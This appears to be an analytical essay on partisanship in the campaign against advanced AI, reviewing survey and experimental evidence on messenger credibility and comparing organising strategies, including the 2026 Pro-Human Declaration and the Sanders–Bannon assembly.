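A movement's political image can also attract people, especially those who dislike the other side. PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* describes Warner's analysis of Pew surveys about the Black Lives Matter, climate and Tea Party protests. For each of the three, hostility to the opposing party predicted who had taken part. For Black Lives Matter and the Tea Party, it explained about half as much of the difference between protesters and other people as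 views on the issues did. For the climate protests, it predicted participation better than concern about the climate did. Being a strong Democrat or Republican mattered much less than disliking the other party.

Surveys like these can't show whether hostility leads people to protest or protesting makes them more hostile, and both are likely. Still, if Warner is right, a Democrat who is only slightly worried about AI might march against it because Trump promotes it. A left-wing image would then make the movement more one-sided by attracting people on the left as well as losing people on the right.

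A left-leaning image might make the movement larger. In the first round of the model, the movement loses 13 recruits if the acceptance rate on the right halves. If the same image made people on the left 20% more likely to accept, it would gain about 15. The movement would end up with slightly more recruits, 87% of them left-leaning.

People who join a movement out of hostility to a president may leave when he does. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney and Rojas surveyed 5,398 demonstrators in the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, interviewed its leaders and observed protests. Many Democrats had joined partly because they opposed the Republicans. After the Democrats won the presidency in 2008, those people stopped coming and the movement shrank, although both wars continued.

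The anti-AI movement could lose Democrats in the same way if their party won the presidency in 2028, even if the new president did little about AI. Anyone who joined mainly because Trump likes data centres would have less reason to stay. PauseAI's founders are less likely to leave over a change of president, since they started campaigning in 2023, when Biden was in office. An election caused the collapse in attendance at anti-war marches, which also suggests that a movement's composition doesn't always change because of its own behaviour.

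### An experiment with political statements about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political statements about AI make people more willing to act. Their discussion paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. They surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) and finished on 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election.

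The researchers randomly divided the respondents into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain, mentioned both possibilities, and promised some support for the technology and some protection for workers. Respondents had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

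They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Like the statements, one petition was optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced, and the wording was similar. Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one).

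The table shows the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result unlikely to arise by chance.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6* | −3.0* | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3* |
| Balanced | +4.0* | −3.5* | −3.4* | +1.3 | −1.4 |
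| Pessimistic | +6.7* | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about three points. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, as one would expect if it reassured people who were worried about their jobs. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition.

Of the three statements, the pessimistic one is closest to what unions and other critics of AI say. It made more people want politicians to act, but it didn't make them any less willing to sign, or noticeably more willing. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise is therefore too broad. But persuading people that AI is a problem for politicians may do little to recruit them.

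The experiment didn't test political coding, because none of the statements had a party label. "Politicising" here means having a politician talk about AI. When asked whether the survey seemed politically biased, 83.8% of respondents said no, and the rest were evenly split on whether it leaned left or right. The effects also didn't differ significantly between left-leaning and right-leaning respondents. If people had seen the pessimistic statement as left-wing, it might well have put off those on the right. To test the effect of a party label, researchers could show everyone the same warning but attribute it to a Democrat for some people, a Republican for others and nobody in particular for the rest.

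Across all four groups, almost 43% of people said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. The link came at the end of the survey, when some people had probably lost interest. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, so about 1% of the whole sample signed the petition warning about AI.

The researchers couldn't match these signatures to the statements people had read, so the three-point falls apply only to what people said they would do. If signing fell in the same proportion as willingness, which fell from 45% to 42%, it would drop from about 3% to 2.8%. A local group inviting a few hundred people wouldn't notice that difference.

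Some details suggest that the effects are larger than three points for certain people. The effects roughly doubled among respondents who made few mistakes in the questions about their statement. Among Americans, the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about five points, although the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. But the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. About a third of the people who began the original survey dropped out before the end, though adjusting for who dropped out didn't weaken the main results.

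The experiment also concerned jobs rather than extinction, and it took place before the parties had taken clear positions on AI. In October 2024, an American who read a politician's warning about AI and workers, with no party label, had little reason to assume that the politician belonged to a particular party. After the campaigns of 2026, many would probably guess that the politician was a Democrat.

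## Does perceived partisanship make AI warnings less believed?

Nobody seems to have tested whether Americans believe a warning about AI less when it comes from the other party. Researchers use the term "messenger effect" when a speaker's identity changes how much people believe a claim. Experiments on other subjects suggest that Americans would trust the speaker less but might not reject the warning itself.

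People may distrust a speaker because of his party, but also because they think he profits from the warning or is an extremist. Suppose an Anthropic employee who donates to Democrats says on television that AI will probably kill everyone. A Republican viewer who dismisses this could be reacting to the donations, the employee's shares in Anthropic or how extreme the claim sounds. If the donations are the problem, a Republican with the same message might be more convincing. If the shares are the problem, the employee could sell them and resign. Neither change would help if the claim itself sounds too extreme.

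### When scientists take sides

*You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* advises people who work on AI risk not to post about unrelated politics. In its example, an expert called Steve posts against a made-up cause, Worm, and later needs to persuade pro-Worm politicians that AI is dangerous. The AI industry can then point to his posts instead of answering his arguments, and can also use them to claim that everyone in AI safety is against Worm.

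The scientific journal *Nature* did something similar in 2020, when it endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups then answered questions about *Nature*, scientists and climate change.

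The table shows how the endorsement changed the answers of people who preferred Trump or Biden. The changes are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. Results marked with an asterisk are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
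| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Humans are changing the climate | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters already thought *Nature* less well informed than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations. Among people who had read about it, the gap was about three and a half times as wide. Zhang also offered everyone articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, and many people wanted this information. Of the Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37% asked for the *Nature*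 article. Reading about the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points.

*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden made his supporters trust the journal only slightly more, and it didn't noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

The last two rows of the table are closest to the question about AI warnings. Everyone in the experiment read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who had just learned about the endorsement trusted the journal much less than those who hadn't, but were about as likely to believe the quotation. The experiment was large enough that its results make a fall in belief of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely.

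This may be because most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021. Fewer have settled views on whether AI could escape human control, so a partisan speaker might reduce belief in that claim more. Zhang's results don't show how long the distrust lasts, since nobody questioned the participants again.

Scientists who argue for a policy seem to lose much less trust than a journal that endorses a candidate. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how advocacy affects trust in a scientist. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, which one of the researchers wrote. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*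 reports that the posts represented six levels of advocacy. The mildest described new evidence, while others called for action of some kind, lower emissions from coal-fired power stations or more nuclear power stations.

Only the nuclear post made people think Wilson less credible. None of the posts reduced trust in climate scientists generally. With about 200 readers for each post, the researchers could have missed a small loss of trust, but probably not one as large as *Nature*'s among Trump supporters. But Wilson never mentioned a party, and readers rated all his posts as more scientific than political. He also fit the stereotype of a scientist as an older white man, and The Conversation suggests that a woman or a scientist who wasn't white might have had less freedom to advocate.

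When Kotcher's results came out, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

### When the speaker is on your side

Republicans may listen to a climate warning from someone they see as one of their own. According to The Journalist's Resource, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested online video advertisements about climate change in two competitive congressional districts in Missouri and Georgia. For a month in 2019, they showed the videos in some randomly chosen postcodes but not in others. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman, the Republican president of a think tank and Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian who studies climate change. The general talked about military bases threatened by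 rising seas.

Afterwards the researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the two districts, including 540 Republicans. The table shows what the Republicans believed.

| Belief about global warming | Saw the videos | Didn't see them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is real | 40% | 33% | 7 points |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% | 10 points |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | 16 points |

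If about half of the 540 Republicans lived where the videos ran, chance could change each difference by about 8 points in either direction, and probably by more because the researchers assigned whole postcodes rather than individuals. The 16-point difference is therefore convincing, but the 7-point one might be due to chance. The study also compared people who saw the videos with people who saw none, so it can't show how much the speakers' conservatism contributed. A Democrat reading the same scripts might have persuaded some Republicans too. Democrats' views also shifted a little, although the videos weren't aimed at them. Among Democrats who saw the videos, 85% thought humans cause global warming, compared with 76% of those who didn't.

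These findings are compatible with Zhang's and Kotcher's because participants were reacting to different things. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement learned that *Nature* had opposed their candidate. Wilson's readers only learned that he wanted power stations to pollute less, which many Republicans could accept. The Republicans who saw the videos heard from people who plainly weren't their opponents. Someone who distrusts the other party but doesn't object to scientists having opinions could react in all these ways.

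Zhang uses a scale that Donner proposed to explain why the results differ from Kotcher's. At one end, scientists describe evidence. Further along, they recommend a policy, and near the other end they tell people what political action to take. On that scale, an AI researcher who calls for safety tests is closer to Wilson, while one who tells people to vote for Democrats because of AI is closer to *Nature*.

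A source also seems to lose the most trust when people first discover its politics. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were already sure it had made one. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives thought Wilson less credible whatever he posted, so he had less credibility to lose with them. This may be because they already saw climate scientists as liberals.

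AI researchers may have more credibility to lose than Wilson. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. Americans viewed AI scientists most negatively, but those views depended less on the respondents' politics than their views of the other two groups did. Republicans who have no opinion about AI researchers' politics could still form one.

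People's low opinion of AI scientists doesn't necessarily make the scientists' warnings less believable. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, that opinion comes mainly from a belief that their work is causing unintended consequences. AI-risk advocates say the same thing, so someone who thinks AI researchers are reckless may well believe a researcher who admits it.

### Experiments about AI

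Few experiments on AI messages vary the speaker, and those that do don't vary the speaker's party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. Some texts said AI saves energy, and others said it uses as much energy as whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

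People then rated how good or bad AI would be for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered their ratings by 30 points when it came from a news outlet and by 28 when it came from a scientist. The content of the text mattered much more than the messenger, which made a clear difference to only one of the many things the researchers measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI. Although the negative text was only about energy, it also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity generally.

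This shows that changing the messenger doesn't always matter. But a Republican might see both scientists and journalists as liberals, and then swapping one for the other wouldn't reveal any effect of party.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of party directly, but with a chatbot as the speaker. In a survey of 2,144 Americans covering six policy topics, ChatGPT tried to change people's minds. When people had first read that it was biased towards the party they opposed, it shifted their opinions 28% less than it otherwise would have.

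*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports how voters responded to statements about AI without being told who made them. The statements came from Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI.

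Voters saw statements about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with the pope's statement that people who build AI must use moral judgement in their work, and 44% agreed with Hawley's that AI is against the working man and serves a powerful elite. Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. These figures measure only the appeal of the words. A comparison with a second group that saw the names would have shown the effect of each speaker. Some Democrats who agreed with Hawley's attack on a rich elite might have disagreed if they had seen his name.

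Toscano and Stone did vary party in a separate experiment about candidates for Congress. They told each person that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who would. A Republican politician can therefore criticise AI companies without putting off Republican voters. The experiment measured voting intentions, though, and someone can vote for a candidate without believing everything she says about AI.

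Testing well-known speakers under their own names would make it hard to tell why people believed one more than another. If they believed the pope more than Altman, the reason could be his religion, his office, his fame or the fact that he doesn't run an AI company. *Conjoint draft*, a plan for an experiment on religion and politics, deals with this by inventing speakers and varying their role, religion and opinions independently. Participants then divide their trust between two of them. Researchers could test AI warnings the same way by varying a speaker's party and financial interests.

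Little research seems to be under way on how a speaker's perceived politics affects whether people believe warnings about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked participants to think about their own identity before they divided $100 between four organisations, but it didn't vary who was speaking. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist who has worked on climate change for over a decade writes that AI safety has no equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies whom different groups trust and trains those messengers.

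### Who gains from a warning?

Critics on the left and the right say that warnings about AI serve the people who make or pay for them. Some say the AI companies benefit, and others say the beneficiaries are the wealthy donors behind AI-risk groups, especially those with ties to effective altruism.

Steve Bannon accused AI companies of using a crisis to their advantage by "creating a moat, a cartel", Scripps News reports. He was speaking at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute in September 2026, where Bernie Sanders also spoke. In his view, companies that ask for safety rules want the public to carry the risk while they keep the profits. He also accused them of covering up the danger. Bannon therefore believes that AI is dangerous and distrusts the companies partly for that reason. His charge would make a listener suspicious of the rules that companies propose, but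 it needn't make anyone less worried about AI.

His argument makes most sense for rules with a high fixed cost. If a law required $20 million of safety tests a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $20 million would have to spend all of it. The larger company might support the law because it would get rid of competitors. Anthropic has paid for a campaign for stricter rules, but the investors and executives behind Leading the Future have spent heavily to keep rules light, which would be surprising if they were trying to build a cartel through regulation.

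PauseAI's proposal is also harder to explain this way. It would ban systems more powerful than today's, and only a few rich companies can afford to build those. The leading company might like that nobody could overtake it during a pause, but it would have to give up the new products its investors are paying for. At the same event, Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. It is hard to see how a company trying to build superintelligence would profit from that.

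The charge against donors rests partly on undisputed facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI-safety organisations over the past decade. The Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman. On the right, Townhall has used such funding to allege a left-wing plot, and Trump has alleged Chinese influence. Effective altruists also have fierce critics on the left.

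Some of this money now pays for other people to deliver the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid someone else to make got 1.6 million. A sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. Viewers presumably trust familiar presenters more than a campaign group they have never heard of. They might trust those presenters less if they saw them as hired to deliver the warning, but no published experiment seems to have measured this.

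Campaigners also reply that many people who have warned about AI had already quit jobs in the industry or had never worked in it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an interview in which he said he was leaving mainly so he could criticise the company freely. That makes it unlikely that he was trying to help Google sell AI, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right.

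Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that people in public debates often dismiss AGI as "a marketing ploy", while AI companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal" (quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). She was in a good position to know what OpenAI's staff believed. But *Making AI Inevitable* also points out that politicians have often deferred to a group of experts that overlaps with technology leaders and think tanks. If company staff, their former colleagues and the researchers they fund all agree, they may be repeating each other's opinions rather than confirming them independently.

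Campaigners against discrimination, surveillance and job losses, which are mostly left-wing causes, often make a different complaint, that warnings about extinction may draw attention away from harm AI companies are already doing. That would benefit the companies whether or not anyone intended it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Neuroscience News reports that more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about catastrophe, and others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination.

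Reading about AI catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about present harms, which is good evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract ordinary readers from those harms. The evidence is weaker for legislators and donors, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which problem to address.

Americans seem to prefer advice from people who don't work for AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from autumn 2025, lists university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists among the sources people trusted on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. However, people who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at non-profits. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and paid for the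 survey, so it has an interest in these results too.

Party may also affect whom people suspect of having a financial motive. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, so they might be more willing to believe a warning from its chief executive, Sam Altman. If a study found this, researchers wouldn't know whether Republicans were less suspicious of his financial motive or were responding to his closeness to Trump.

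### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. He also tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Journalists soon found that he had used online forums run by PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

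PauseAI told Goldman that the man linked to the attack had posted 34 messages on its public server in two years and that none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said that he had held no role in the group, that it vets its volunteers and that its ban on violence had always been clear. She was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration when reporters began asking her about the attack, and she felt that people were smearing PauseAI.

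Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that one of Stop AI's co-founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence. Valerie Sizemore, one of the leaders, argued that peaceful protest had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

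Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, blames their message. She acknowledges that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that repeated claims that extinction is imminent can radicalise anxious young people, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, however, thinks it would be wrong to hold groups responsible for an attack merely because they exist. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can build resentment and lead a few of them to violence.

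Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the danger of radicalisation, that danger is no reason to doubt the warning about AI. It does give people who issue the warning a reason to be careful about how they do it. People who believe the warning also have practical reasons to reject violence, because hurting one executive wouldn't stop other companies, and a treaty needs the support of governments and voters.

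No published poll seems to have measured whether the attack made people trust AI-risk advocates less. Opposition to local data centres rose in both parties between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, one taken before the attack and one after, so the attack evidently didn't cause a general swing in favour of the industry. But opponents of data centres have little to do with PauseAI, so people could have turned against AI-risk advocates without changing their answers about data centres. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison still described AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

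There is some evidence that warnings about extinction work badly even without any link to violence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives.

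People may nonetheless accept the warning. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 66% of adults said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 61% and 66% said the same of each of the other five risks listed. The two surveys measured different things, since someone can think extinction is a good reason to stop and still feel no urge to act. An AI-risk group that fails to recruit people with this message may therefore underestimate how many of them believe it.

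## Should campaigners avoid party politics, take a side or organise on both?

Campaigners against AI disagree about how to handle party politics. Some want a single movement open to everyone. Some expect the opposition to end up on the left and want to organise there, while others prefer separate groups on the left and the right. Still others would rather persuade experts and company employees than the public. Parts of the movement are already trying each strategy, but nobody has compared their results. The most informative case is an alliance that the Future of Life Institute brought together in 2026, whose members agreed on principles much more easily than on policies.

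### One movement for everyone

PauseAI US takes a non-partisan approach and says it has members of all political affiliations. The reasoning for this approach is that AI could harm people whatever their politics and that major laws usually need votes from both parties. A movement that joins one side also gives supporters of the other a reason to ignore it.

Local campaigns against data centres come closest to avoiding party politics. Dan Bonello, who organised against a proposed one in Howell Township, described a crowd that ranged from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. "It's not political," he said. Understanding AI reports that the township paused data-centre development for six months and that the developer later gave up. Nationally, the news site Heatmap found that 40% of projects that met local opposition were cancelled, although some of them might have failed anyway.

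Bonello's neighbours could work together because they all wanted the same thing, which a planning commission could grant. National campaigners have to choose a remedy, and most remedies already appeal more to one party than to the other. Calling a movement neutral doesn't achieve much by itself. Extinction Rebellion said it was neutral, yet hardly any Conservatives came to its London protests. A neutral label might still bring in a few more conservatives than a left-wing one would, but no one has tested this for anti-AI campaigns.

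### Building on the left

Some effective altruists argue that careful wording can't stop AI from becoming a party issue. They think opposition to AI will end up on the left whatever AI-risk advocates do, because the industry's leaders have already sided with the right, while the left distrusts big business and likes regulation. If the advocates stay away, they say, a different left-wing movement will grow without them and may have little interest in extinction. One version of the argument favours working with trade unions, which are much larger than PauseAI and which people who lose their jobs to AI would naturally turn to.

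A national walkout on 20 October 2026 suggests what a movement built this way would look like. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers' page, lists 22 partner groups. They include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the federal immigration enforcement agency. At least three partners, including Stop the AI Race, campaign mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. None of the 22 is obviously conservative.

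Organisers expected walkouts in more than 50 places, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. Dozens of students took part at one of them, a state university campus in Purchase, New York, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). An average of 50 people at 50 places would make 2,500, over ten times as many as marched in San Francisco in March. Groups that already have members and campus branches can evidently help AI-risk advocates reach more people. They also tend to reach people on the left. Of the 22 walkouts that Irreplaceable listed in advance, 19 were at universities.

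A movement confined to the left would struggle to change federal law while Trump is president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported a strict AI law, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In states that Democrats control, the movement could win without Republican votes, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

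If the left will oppose AI anyway, as forecast, an extra organiser may instead achieve more on the right, where few others are working. The forecast could also be wrong, since Republicans were the more worried party as recently as 2023.

### Separate groups on the left and the right

Another proposal is for left-wing and right-wing groups to stay separate but support each other, for example by endorsing the same bill and not attacking each other. Socialists could then campaign without pretending to be neutral, and without making conservatives who fear AI listen to speeches about monopolies.

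Since protesters mostly recruit their friends, a conservative group would probably also reach people whom a left-leaning one rarely meets. Humans First is the main attempt so far. The Center for AI Safety helped it early on, and other conservatives called it a left-wing front as a result. A right-wing group that raised its own money would be less open to that charge, but it would need conservative donors willing to oppose Trump on AI.

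Separate groups may also make conflicting promises. If one attracts conservatives by presenting China as the enemy while another campaigns for a treaty with China, each makes the other's task harder. Supporters of separate groups predict that two would recruit more people in total than one mixed group. Nobody knows how many ordinary members Humans First has, so this prediction can't be tested yet.

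### Persuading experts and insiders

For years most AI-risk advocates avoided mass campaigning and relied on what Alys Key, writing in Transformer, called "an inside game" of technical research and private persuasion. The case for this approach is that a fairly small number of researchers, executives and officials make most of the decisions about advanced AI. They can follow a technical argument and act on it without waiting for an election. A mass campaign needs simpler messages and attracts politicians looking for votes, which can make an issue partisan.

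Some protesters use public action mainly to influence insiders. Before the San Francisco march, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every other company joined it, and he said, "I think so." Trazzi told Understanding AI that support from Google's employees had been crucial. But Hassabis risked very little with his answer, since the other companies had not agreed to pause.

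Warnings from people inside the AI industry seemed to be working in September 2026, when leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Trump responded within days. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes his post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Republicans therefore received a strong party cue even though the warning he was responding to came from company executives rather than from protesters or Democrats.

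The executives' appeal also drew a familiar accusation of self-interest. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, a technology official in Trump's first administration, comparing the calls for regulation with AT&T's in 1913. He said the telephone company had wanted to eliminate its competitors and got a 70-year monopoly. Experts without shares in an AI company would be harder to dismiss this way, though they would have less influence over what the companies build.

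The insiders' warnings may have helped the mass campaign more than they helped to keep AI out of party politics. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and several researchers. We can't know whether the parties would have stayed closer together if AI-risk advocates had never campaigned in public.

### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the broadest attempt to unite opponents of the AI industry. The coalition behind it wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The institute counts 33 principles (TAG24 reported 34), which cover human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty and the responsibility of companies.

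Some of the principles are specific, such as that AI systems should not become legal persons, that companies should label bots as bots, and that executives should face criminal charges for certain serious harms. Signing therefore committed people to more than a general preference for humanity, though Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration".

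The list of supporters is politically broad. The organisations include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, PauseAI, ControlAI and Humans First. The individuals include Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. More than a million people had signed it by the time Scripps News published *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*.

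The institute also tested the principles on 1,004 likely voters. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred a future in which humans stay in charge to one of fast, lightly regulated AI. But the first option also included strong privacy, protection for children and limits on concentrated power, while the other combined fast progress with leaving markets to decide what works. A voter who wanted any of the protections had a reason to choose the first option, so the result probably overstates support for an actual law, which would have drawbacks and opponents.

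A statement of principles can leave out costs and enforcement, on which political opponents may disagree. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative responds to an article by Sanders. He says he has opposed Sanders in nearly every major fight but shares his fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. He expects them to disagree as soon as they discuss solutions, because he is reluctant to ask for new regulation.

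### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly for nearly 300 people in a Washington hotel. Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, describes the aim as convincing Congress to work faster. The speakers included the heads of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Amy Kremer of Humans First. Religious leaders, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part.

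The speakers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted to ban systems too powerful for people to control. Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring district, talked about the dignity of work and said that God had given people dominion over the planet, so technology should be their tool. Each man could make an argument that would sound natural to his own voters without having to adopt the other's.

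Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both wanted tougher rules and attacked the power of technology bosses. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes Sanders saying that regulating AI is "as American as apple pie" and Bannon saying that Americans won't be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They also partly agreed about superintelligence, since Bannon had signed an earlier call from the institute to prohibit it.

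They disagreed most clearly about China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He would stop chip sales to China, end exchanges of technology and knowledge, and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

It would be difficult to pursue both a treaty and Bannon's quarantine of China. Under a treaty, each country would need to check what the other was building, which would require continuing contact between their experts. A government could stop selling chips to China and offer to resume sales in return for a pause, but Bannon didn't present his quarantine as a bargaining move. The two plans also depend on different people. Sanders's ban needs an act of Congress, while much of Bannon's plan needs Trump's agreement instead,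 because the executive branch already controls chip exports and visas.

Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson said the two men didn't wish to appear together and were not coordinating. The assembly was therefore closer to separate groups supporting each other than to a single movement. Sanders could speak to an audience that included Bannon's allies without endorsing Bannon's views on immigration, and Bannon could speak to Sanders's allies without endorsing socialism.

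### The socialist case against the alliance

Keeping this distance didn't satisfy everyone on the left. In *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site accuses Sanders and the union leaders of making the "fascist right" look legitimate by appearing beside Bannon and Kremer. It argues the purpose was to confuse and weaken opposition to Trump. It also notes that the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, although its speakers denounced oligarchs.

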